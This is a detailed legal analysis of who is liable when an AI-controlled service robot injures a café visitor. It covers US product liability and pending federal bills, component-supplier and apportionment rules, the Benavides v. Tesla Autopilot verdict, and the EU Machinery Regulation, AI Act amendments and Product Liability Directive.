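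The *Restatement* allows a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. If the robot had flung the bowl across an empty room, that would probably be enough to infer a defect. A collision in a crowded café is weaker evidence, since careful human waiters also collide with people. The visitor would also have to address the possibility that the integrator's change to the walking speed caused the collision. In *Elmore*, the court distinguished an earlier case in which an abrasive disc broke after a previous worker had used it, because mishandling was as likely as a flaw to have caused the break. The robot maker would argue that the café's robot, which the integrator had altered, is more like the disc.

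### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a product liability law for AI. The most detailed proposal is the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. It would let any injured person sue an AI developer in federal court, even if they had not bought anything. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee covers AI built into hardware, so it should apply to robots.

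Much of the bill follows the *Restatement*. Victims would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable", and they could rely on the accident itself to support an inference of a defect. Developers would have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and states could keep stronger protections. The section on warnings protects bystanders less well. Developers would not have to warn of dangers that are obvious to the product's user. The bill presumes that dangers are not obvious to users under 18, but this would not help a toddler knocked over by someone else's robot, because the toddler is not a user.

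The bill would also treat an AI product as defective if it violated a safety regulation meant to prevent the harm in question. Few such regulations exist yet. In *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, Ingold (2026) notes that the US consumer safety regulator has no finished mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. Ingold proposes that companies following an established safety framework be liable only for negligence and that all others be strictly liable, but concedes that this cannot work until someone defines compliance.

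Newer proposals focus on software. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It could help bystanders if the final text covers physical injuries by robots. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy deals with hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), so it would not help a bystander scalded by soup.

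The visitor's whole claim rests on state law, and federal lawmakers have also tried to override state AI laws. Ingold recounts that the Senate defeated a ten-year moratorium on such laws, and that President Trump then set up a task force to challenge them in court. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed blocking state rules on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026) reports that the draft expressly exempts common law and laws that apply to everyone. Ordinary product liability should therefore still apply, but California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI is less secure because it applies specifically to AI and covers developers as well as users.

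*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill in September 2026. It would override state AI laws and require the developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not yet published a text. If the final wording also blocked state injury claims, the visitor would lose an existing remedy and gain nothing in return, because a scald is not a catastrophic risk in the bill's sense. Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, are preparing AI bills that include company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

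## How is the loss divided when several parties contributed?

If a separate company trained the model inside the café's robot, the visitor will probably want to sue both that company and the robot maker, because the model company's engineers chose the training data and it may have more money than a young robotics firm. But American law makes it harder to hold a parts supplier liable than the company that sells the finished machine. If a court finds several defendants liable, it has to divide the damages among them, which matters a great deal when one of them is bankrupt.

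### When the model is only a component

Under section 5 of the *Restatement*, a company that supplies a component is generally liable for an injury caused by the finished product only if the component was defective and that defect caused the injury, or if the company took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration created a defect that caused the injury. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), and Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, on California's standard jury instructions, quotes much the same test.

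Under the rule, the supplier of a component that isn't defective also generally has no duty to warn about the dangers of the finished product, according to The Florida Bar. Otherwise, a company whose part goes into hundreds of different products would have to study the dangers of each one.

Even the most important part of a machine can count as a component. In a case over generator-related deaths that later reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the trial court held that Fuji had made only the engine and owed no duty to the people who died. The developer of a robot's model could similarly argue that it made only a component and owed no duty to an injured bystander, although no American court appears to have ruled on that argument.

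Much then depends on what counts as a substantial part in integrating a component into a product. Carter treated this as the one primary issue in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, a Texas appeal over a workplace injury. According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, a supplier can play a substantial part by designing a component specifically for the product, or by helping to redesign the product around the component. Giving technical advice about the component is not enough by itself.

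A robot maker might rent a general-purpose model through an online interface, sending it camera images and getting back a plan. Other customers may be using the same model to write emails, so its developer has a strong claim to protection from liability. The injured visitor would have to show that the model itself was defective, and a defect is hard to define in a model with no particular purpose. An error rate that is harmless in a chatbot may be intolerable in a robot carrying soup, but the robot maker chose that use and could have tested the model for it.

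The visitor's best chance here is probably to blame an update. A developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight, which Fuji could not do with an engine in a generator that someone had already bought. If the new version was worse at noticing seated people, the visitor could point to a specific fault in the component.

The developer is much more exposed to liability if it built the model jointly with the robot maker. Its participation looks substantial if its staff recorded demonstrations on that robot, trained the model for its hands and walking speed, and helped decide how often the planner receives new images. The visitor must still show that the defect came from the joint work. If the two companies agreed to leave out a collision filter, the developer could hardly blame the maker alone, but it should not be liable for a badly designed emergency stop it had nothing to do with.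 After an accident with Robot.com's R-noid, a court would want to know how closely the company had worked with its model developer, Physical Intelligence.

The developer of an openly downloadable model is the hardest party to sue if someone else fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own examples). The *HazardArena* experiments showed that fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous without anyone intending it. The visitor's expert could run the original and fine-tuned versions through the same simulated café. If the robot walked into customers only with the fine-tuned version, the visitor should sue whoever did the fine-tuning. If it did so with both, the original may have been defective, but its developer could reply that it had published a research tool and never offered it for café work. It is also unsettled whether strict liability applies to a company that gives its software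 away.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) might help the visitor with a warning claim. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains that the case concerned Navy ship pumps and turbines that needed asbestos parts to work as intended. The Court held that the manufacturers had to warn about the combination if they had reason to know it was dangerous and no reason to think users would realise this. A vision-language-action model needs a robot to work as intended, so its developer arguably has a similar duty. But the decision covers only maritime law, and state courts don't have to follow it. EU law is stricter and lets victims directly sue the makers of defective components, including software.

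### Who pays when one defendant is bankrupt

Suppose a court values the visitor's injuries at $300,000. It finds the robot maker 40% responsible, the integrator 30%, the café 20% (including its employee's share) and the model developer 10%. The integrator is bankrupt and had no insurance.

Under *joint and several liability*, the visitor can collect the full $300,000 from any of the liable defendants, and would sensibly pick one that can pay. If the visitor collects from the robot maker, it can then claim *contribution*, which is reimbursement from the other defendants for their shares. It would get $60,000 from the café and $30,000 from the developer but nothing from the integrator, so it would bear $210,000. Some states instead divide the integrator's unpaid $90,000 among the solvent defendants in proportion to their blame.

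Under *several-only liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. The visitor collects $210,000 and bears the rest of the loss, despite having done nothing wrong.

| | Share of blame | Joint and several, then contribution | Joint and several, missing share spread | Several only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | 40% | $210,000 | $171,400 | $120,000 |
| Integrator (bankrupt) | 30% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
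| Café | 20% | $60,000 | $85,700 | $60,000 |
| Model developer | 10% | $30,000 | $42,900 | $30,000 |
| Visitor's uncompensated loss | 0% | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |

Many states mix the two rules. In California, defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $100,000 of the visitor's loss was economic, the visitor could collect all of that and 70% of the other $200,000, or $240,000 in total. As an exception, California courts hold companies in the supply chain of a single defective product jointly liable for the whole loss. Other states impose joint liability only on a defendant that bears more than a certain share of the blame, often half, which none of the café defendants would reach.

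When the integrator is bankrupt, someone else has to bear its share of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the developer might have to pay $300,000 even though it was only 10% to blame. That can seem harsh, but the companies, unlike the visitor, could have checked whether their business partners were insured. This seems a good reason to make the companies carry the risk, apart from how each rule affects their spending on safety.

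The percentages are also much less precise than they look, because juries have no formula for setting them. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping the causal links between developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. They would treat the AI system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of the human choices behind the system. If the café robot's planner had identified the seated visitor but had no way to alert the action model, the map would point to whoever designed the connection between them. The map might help a jury, but the jury would still have to decide what percentage to assign to each party.

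### What contracts can and cannot shift

An indemnity clause, which Litton lacked in its dispute with Ford, can move a share of the loss from one company to another. If the robot maker had agreed to indemnify the model developer, the maker would also bear the developer's $30,000, for a total of $240,000 in the first version of joint and several liability or $150,000 under several-only liability. An indemnity protects a company only if the company that gave it can pay, so a promise from the bankrupt integrator would be worth nothing to the maker.

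Open models usually come with terms that put the risk on whoever uses them. Physical Intelligence published its openpi robot software under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence provides the software "as is", makes users responsible for deciding whether it is suitable, and excludes the contributors' liability for damages, including for negligence, as far as the law allows. A company that sells its own warranty on the software must indemnify the contributors against claims that result from that warranty.

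Terms for paid services can go further. A 2021 version of Google's general terms for its programming interfaces prohibited any use in which a failure could lead to death or personal injury. It also required business customers to indemnify Google for claims arising from misuse. That kind of ban would be hard to reconcile with marketing a model for controlling robots. Robot makers also try to shift responsibility to their customers. On its product page for the G1, Unitree has asked buyers not to modify the robot dangerously and to keep a sufficient distance from it, which would be difficult in a café.

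These terms can settle which company finally pays, but they cannot take away the visitor's right to sue, because the visitor never agreed to them. The terms may still matter as evidence. A developer that banned dangerous uses can argue that it had no part in designing the robot, and a maker that ignored the ban will look careless. But if the developer helped the maker break the ban, the ban would do little to protect the developer.

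### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows how a jury can divide blame for injuring bystanders between a careless human and the company behind the software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that type of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

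McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). There was also plenty of evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattention. He frequently got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

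The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have disabled Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied that no car of that year had all these features, and that none would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that a car that braked for objects outside its lane might also brake for nonexistent hazards and be hit from behind.

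That is a reasonable objection to the braking proposal, but it does not answer the complaint about unsuitable roads. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. Since the car already applied a lower speed limit on other roads, its software could evidently detect that McGee was on an unsuitable one.

Causation was the weakest part of the victims' case. Their experts conceded that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. They blamed his complacency and confusion about what the system could do. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the name "Autopilot" helped this argument because critics had long called it misleading. The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data,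 although Tesla points out that the judge had rejected a claim that it did so in bad faith.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's losses at $70 million, according to the Expert Institute. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million, or about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the whole amount, less any credit for McGee's settlement.

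The jury then ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, far more than it had saved by sharing the blame. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, says the judge let the jury consider punitive damages because of Tesla's marketing, combined with testimony about its design choices and warnings. Tesla had earlier refused an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court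 to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled since.

The division of blame could also affect the punitive damages, which the two sides agreed before the trial to limit to a multiple of the compensation. Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce the total bill to $172 million, while the victims say the multiple applies to all the compensation, including McGee's share (Michigan Public (2025)). If the victims are right, the limit would not reduce the punitive damages.

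Juries don't always hold the software's maker liable. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). A newer lawsuit could test how much a bystander's innocence changes that result. A Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, whose family is suing both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators have since found that the driver fully pressed the accelerator and overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*), so Tesla will probably repeat the argument it made in Florida. But the case may settle before it reaches a jury, as another lawsuit over an Autopilot death did in September 2026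 (Carscoops, 2026, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*).

### When there is no driver

The jury in *Benavides* put most of the blame on the driver, who had a legal duty to watch the road and could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. Nobody in the café is in that position. The employee gave an instruction and may have turned to another table before the robot moved. A jury could assign some of the driver's share to the café for using the robot in a crowded room, but much of it would probably go to the companies that designed the robot to work without constant supervision.

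Tesla's strongest argument would also be weaker for a robot. McGee directly overrode the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator, but a robot's designers determine how it responds to the word "quickly", including whether it walks faster while carrying an open bowl of soup.

Two of the three features that Tesla left out have close equivalents in a robot. A maker could prevent the robot from handling hot liquids in crowded rooms, much as Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and a collision filter would serve the same purpose as automatic braking. The third feature, driver monitoring, makes sense only if a human is supervising the robot, as remote operators sometimes do with 1X's NEO. A jury might blame an inattentive remote operator as heavily as the Tesla jury blamed McGee, but if the operator worked for the robot maker, the maker would have to pay the operator's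 share as well as its own.

The 23 strikeouts may be the most useful precedent for the visitor. Suppose the café's robot had repeatedly stopped too close to customers, the staff had restarted it each time, and the maker had received the logs. The maker could blame the staff, but it would also have to explain why it let them keep restarting the robot.

The visitor's case would be harder in one respect, because the robot maker, model developer and integrator would each have a reason to blame the other two. Tesla made both the car and the software, so the jury could give it a single share. In Florida and many other states, a jury can also assign blame to someone who is not on trial, as the Tesla jury did with McGee. If the visitor sued only the robot maker there, the maker could blame the absent developer and the visitor might never collect the developer's share, so suing all the companies together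 would be safer.

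## What do the EU's machine safety rules require, and how do they affect liability?

If the café were in the EU, the visitor could also ask whether the robot maker or the integrator had broken a safety law. The main one is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It controls what companies may sell. It gives injured people no right to compensation, but a breach can help them prove a claim.

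Robots first supplied under the old directive can stay on the market, so cafés will be using machines from both periods for some years.

### Which robots the Regulation covers

The Regulation covers powered machines with moving parts joined "for a specific application". A general-purpose robot should meet that definition if the robot, as delivered, can carry soup. It should also qualify if it lacks only the software for a use that its maker foresaw, because the definition of machinery includes such machines. A maker might argue that the robot has no specific application and is only "partly completed machinery", which is subject to lighter requirements, but that argument should fail in both cases.

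The Regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances that come under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and its preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The wording leaves room for the maker of a humanoid sold only for housework to claim the same exclusion, although it would be odd to treat a machine that walks around a toddler like a stationary appliance. A robot leased to a café is not a domestic appliance, so the rest of this section assumes that the Regulation applies.

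### What the maker has to do before selling the robot

The maker must start with a risk assessment that covers the robot's intended use and its foreseeable misuse, including any use outside the instructions that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". The maker must identify the dangers and estimate the likelihood and severity of each injury they could cause. It must then reduce the risks in a fixed order, first removing dangers through design where it can, then adding protection against those that remain, and only then relying on warnings.

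For hot soup, the maker should first consider a closed container or a slower walk, then a sensor, and last a warning in the manual. It should also expect employees to tell a robot waiter to hurry. The preamble adds that a maker whose machine normally serves consumers should allow for their lack of experience, so the maker has to plan for the visitor's ignorance of robots.

The control system must be designed so that faults, errors in its logic and foreseeable human mistakes do not create danger. It must also withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders, which could include a customer's disguised instruction. Nothing the robot holds may fall or fly out, and the maker must protect people from hot material the machine might eject. The drafters probably had factory machines in mind, but these last two requirements arguably cover a spilled bowl of soup.

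The Regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a maker to meet every objective, but requires the maker to get as close as possible. This allowance matters for learned models because none could meet the rule that its errors must never cause danger, if that rule were read literally. After an accident, the two sides would therefore argue about what was technically achievable when the maker sold the robot, much as they would under the American risk-utility test.

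Other requirements apply to robots that share space with people:

- **Contact.** The maker must prevent dangerous contact with moving parts or fit protective devices, and must take account of people who are near the robot without working with it.
- **Detection.** A machine that travels without constant human control must stay in an enclosed zone, detect people, pets and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A café cannot fence off its customers, so its robot needs detection.
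- **Stopping.** Machines normally have to cut power to their motors after a stop, which would make a humanoid fall over. The Regulation does not apply that rule to travelling, and it permits a monitored stop with the power on. An emergency stop must not create additional risks.
- **Autonomy.** A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

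The limit on autonomy is hard to apply to a robot that does whatever the staff ask. If the maker defines the task as "restaurant work", the limit excludes almost nothing. Defining it as carrying covered dishes along certain aisles protects customers but removes some of the flexibility the café is paying for.

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also let a human supervise them remotely. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area, by camera if necessary. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but the machine must alert them to danger and must not run while the supervisory function is off.

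A remote supervisor with about a second to react would probably not have saved the visitor. Supervision could have helped more if earlier near misses had led someone to take the robot out of service. A remote worker who steers the robot's arms is doing more than supervising, so the rules for remote-controlled machines apply. For example, the robot must stop automatically if the worker loses control of it.

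### Records that may not reach the victim

The robot must identify the software it needs to operate safely and show this information at any time in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software or settings. That evidence would help the visitor prove that someone had raised the walking speed, and perhaps when.

Makers must also ensure that the robot can log interventions and safety software versions, and the log must be kept for five years after each upload. If the robot has self-evolving behaviour, its software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and this data must remain available for one year. But the Regulation requires both sets of records "exclusively" so that a national authority can check compliance. It does not give victims access to them, and it is unclear how far the word "exclusively" would limit a court's power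 to order disclosure.

The decision records may also cover too little. They concern safety systems, so they could show that the person detector missed the visitor but not why the planner chose that route. And a year is a short time for an injured person to find a lawyer, identify the companies and learn that the data exists. The visitor should promptly report the accident to the authority, which can request the records while they still exist.

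### When an outside body must check the robot

Most makers assess their own machines. They prepare a technical file, declare that the machine complies and attach the CE mark. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an independent assessment. Two of them cover machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function, one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine.

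The independent assessor, called a notified body, can examine the design, verify each unit, or approve and monitor the maker's quality system. If the learned system is built into the robot, the compulsory check covers only that system, so a notified body could approve the person detector without testing how the robot carries soup.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Many robots use a frozen model, which changes only when someone installs an update, so a maker can argue that the model does not evolve by itself. The preamble partly supports this argument, because it exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" from outside checks.

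But the same sentence describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and a vision-language-action model isn't programmed that way. The preamble also gives opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside checks, and a frozen model has both. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reports that industry representatives consider the meaning of these categories unsettled.

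The maker's reading fits the word "self-evolving" better, but it has a strange result. A frozen model that decides whether a person is in the way could avoid an outside check, while a similar model that adjusts slightly to each café would need one. Even a robot with a frozen model may change its behaviour, for example if it stores corrections from staff and uses them to choose its next route.

The other condition is that the system ensures a safety function, which the Regulation defines as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A model that recognises people and stops the robot would meet this condition, but one that only works out how to grip a bowl would not.

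A maker could therefore avoid the outside check by leaving person detection to conventional sensors and software. Barez recommends independent protection of this kind, so this is not necessarily a loophole. It becomes one if the conventional system only stops the robot at the last moment and the learned model does most of the steering around customers. The maker would then have to explain why avoiding people was not a protective measure.

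### When the integrator becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it. They must assess the risks, carry out the right conformity procedure and declare that the modified machine complies. The only exception is for non-professionals who modify their own machine for their own use.

A modification, which can be purely digital, is substantial only if it happens after the machine went on the market or into service, the original maker did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

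Suppose the maker limited the café robot to 0.8 metres a second and the integrator raised this to 1.5. If the robot kept moving at full speed for 1.1 seconds, the worst case Ding and colleagues measured, it would travel about 0.9 metres at the old limit and 1.65 metres at the new one. A faster robot may also need longer to stop. The person detector would have to react to people much farther away, which would probably mean changing the safety control system.

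| What the integrator did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Chose a higher speed within the range the maker offers | Not substantial, because the maker planned for it |
| Overrode the maker's limit, so that the detector needs a longer range | Probably substantial |
| Trained the model on the café's dishes, as the maker's manual allows | Probably not substantial |
| Retrained the model without the maker's approval, so that it passes closer to customers | Substantial if it calls for the kinds of protection described above |

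The integrator might also count as a distributor, for example if it supplied the robot to the café as well as adapting it. The threshold for becoming a manufacturer is then lower, because a distributor crosses it by modifying a product in a way that *might* affect compliance, even if no new protective device is needed. An integrator that only provides a service could therefore make the same change without taking on the manufacturer's duties.

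The original maker remains responsible for its own mistakes after an integrator becomes a manufacturer. If the robot was already dangerous at 0.8 metres a second, the maker is still responsible for having sold it in that condition. The rule mainly stops the integrator from relying on an assessment that somebody else carried out on a slower robot.

### Moving machines out of the AI Act's main rules

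The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These requirements originally applied directly to some AI in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which covers products to which most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly.

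The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by an existing law. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments can each block a delegated act but not rewrite it.

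The argument for the change is that a company could otherwise have to prove the same thing twice under two sets of rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Under the new approach, the manufacturer should not need one assessment of that system under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

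The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that workers have exchanged firm rules for a promise. In an article for Social Europe, it imagines a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to explain the failure. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the ETUC replies that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. It also argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The 2026 law's preamble supports this by listing provisions that let companies combine their risk and quality checks.

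The Machinery Regulation limits autonomous behaviour, requires records of safety decisions and requires an outside body to assess some learned systems, so the ETUC overstates the gap when it says the Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But the Regulation has no detailed rules on training data or on reporting serious incidents. Both matter for robots, because a model trained on too few recordings of children may fail to detect a child, and a maker that learns its robot has scalded someone could prevent it from scalding others.

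The complaint about delay is less convincing, because the same 2026 law postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for all products of this kind until 2 August 2028. They would not have applied to machinery before then anyway, so the move itself causes a delay only if the Commission misses its deadline. The greater danger is that the new requirements will be weaker or will apply to too few robots.

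AI built into a machine generally counts as high-risk only if it is both a safety component and part of a machine whose category requires an outside assessment. If frozen models do not trigger that assessment, a café robot could be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

The meaning of "safety component" matters too. Under the 2026 law, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and the law's preamble leaves the provider to determine that purpose. It excludes AI meant only for convenience or efficiency. A robot maker might describe its action model that way, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, which plausibly covers a model that moves a robot's arms. The Commission has consulted on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk AI, including in machinery, according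 to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

### What the robot standards leave out

The Regulation mostly sets objectives, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. Following a standard is voluntary, but if the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. *joint industry position cybersecurity ai related provisions*, a paper by industry groups, complained that new standards on matters such as software records were not due until late 2026, too late for companies to adapt.

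No current robot standard is a good fit for a language-instructed humanoid in a café. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their work cells. It includes detailed rules for robots that work beside people, but it excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. ISO 13482, from 2014, is closer because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. It requires makers to keep the risk from a robot's wrong decisions acceptably low. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly.

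ISO 25785-1, still in preparation, covers robots that must actively balance to stay upright. It should help with stopping a humanoid without making it fall on someone, but it is written for industrial robots, so a robot in a café would again be outside its scope.

These standards concentrate on physical hazards such as speed, force, stability and the reliability of a stop, and they leave out much of what is new about a robot that takes spoken orders. A limit on contact force, for example, would not stop a robot from pouring boiling water on someone. The standards also provide no established test of whether a robot asks about an ambiguous order, refuses a dangerous one, or slows down when carrying hot liquid even if someone has told it to move "quickly".

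Under the Regulation, if one control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to take and ask for confirmation where necessary. A microphone through which someone can request almost anything is arguably such a control. Robots with self-evolving behaviour should also, where relevant, respond appropriately to people's words and gestures and tell their operators what they plan to do and why. In the café, the robot could usefully announce, "Someone is in the way, so I will wait."

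Until better standards exist, makers have to do more of this work themselves. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise companies to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also on the state of science and technology. A maker that tested only contact force could struggle to defend that choice, because researchers have already published broader tests such as *HazardArena*.

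### How a breach or a CE mark affects a claim

National authorities enforce the Regulation. They can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a robot, and member states set the penalties. These penalties do not compensate the visitor, who still has to bring a claim under product liability or national tort law.

A breach of these rules makes such a claim easier. If the robot had no working way to detect people, the visitor could argue that it lacked a safeguard the law required and was therefore defective. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, courts presume a defect after some breaches. A breach can also be evidence of fault. In Germany, for example, someone who negligently breaks a law meant to protect individuals can owe compensation to the person harmed.

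The breach has to concern the danger that caused the injury. A maker's failure to print its email address on the robot, for example, has nothing to do with a scald. A missing software log is a less obvious case. It did not cause the robot to hit anyone, but without it there may be no evidence of what did, and a court could reasonably hold that against the company responsible for the log.

The risk assessment could be the most revealing document. If the maker identified the danger of rushing with hot soup there and did nothing about it, the maker knew about the risk. If the maker left the danger out, it has to explain how it overlooked something so ordinary. The maker must keep its technical file for at least ten years, but the file is kept for the authorities rather than for injured people.

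The café has fewer duties under the Regulation, which applies mainly to companies that make, import or sell machines. The café's responsibilities come mostly from workplace and tort law. But the maker's instructions must describe where the robot is meant to travel and what dangers remain. If the café ignored an instruction to keep the robot out of crowded aisles, the visitor would have good evidence that the café was careless.

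Compliance helps a defendant but does not rule out liability. The Regulation allows authorities to act against a machine that meets every requirement and is still dangerous, so it would be strange for a civil court to treat compliance as proof of safety. EU product liability law protects a maker if complying with a legal requirement made the product defective. That defence would rarely work here, because no provision requires a robot to take the shortest path or walk quickly with an open bowl.

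A CE mark should also carry more weight when an outside body checked the robot. If a notified body tested the person detector in crowded rooms, the maker has useful evidence that the detector was reasonable. The mark adds little to the maker's own claim that the robot was safe if the maker decided its frozen model needed no outside check and approved the robot itself.

American courts generally take a similar view. Under the *Restatement*, violating a safety regulation can make a product defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, while compliance is relevant but usually not decisive. A US court would not enforce the EU's rules, but they could still help an American victim. If the maker sold the same robot in Europe with a lower speed limit or a better person detector, the visitor's lawyer could present the European version as a reasonable alternative design.

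## What must an injured bystander prove under EU liability law?

In the EU, the visitor's strongest claim will usually be against the companies that made the robot, because they are liable for defects even if they were careful. The main law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which every member state must write into its own law with little room for changes. The visitor must prove an injury, a defect and a causal link between them, though a court will sometimes presume the defect or the link. Claims against the café and its employee depend on national law, which varies much more between member states.

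### Which losses and products count

The Directive compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a child who needed therapy after being scalded could claim for it. The visitor can recover medical bills and lost earnings in every member state, but compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The Directive covers a ruined coat and a laptop used for both work and leisure, but not a laptop used only for work. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, victims no longer bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the old rules.

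The Directive expressly defines software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. American courts still disagree on whether software is a product. Under the Directive's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, AI systems are software and their providers are manufacturers. The preamble also gives a voice-assistant service that lets people control products by speaking as an example. Such a service counts as a component if the product's maker built it in or agreed to its use, so a developer that runs the robot's planner on its own servers could not avoid liability by calling it a service.

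A model developer might still argue that a file of learned numbers is only information and therefore not a product, because the Directive's preamble excludes information and "mere source code". This argument seems weak, since the file produces motor commands when it runs, and the Directive treats digital files that control machine tools as products.

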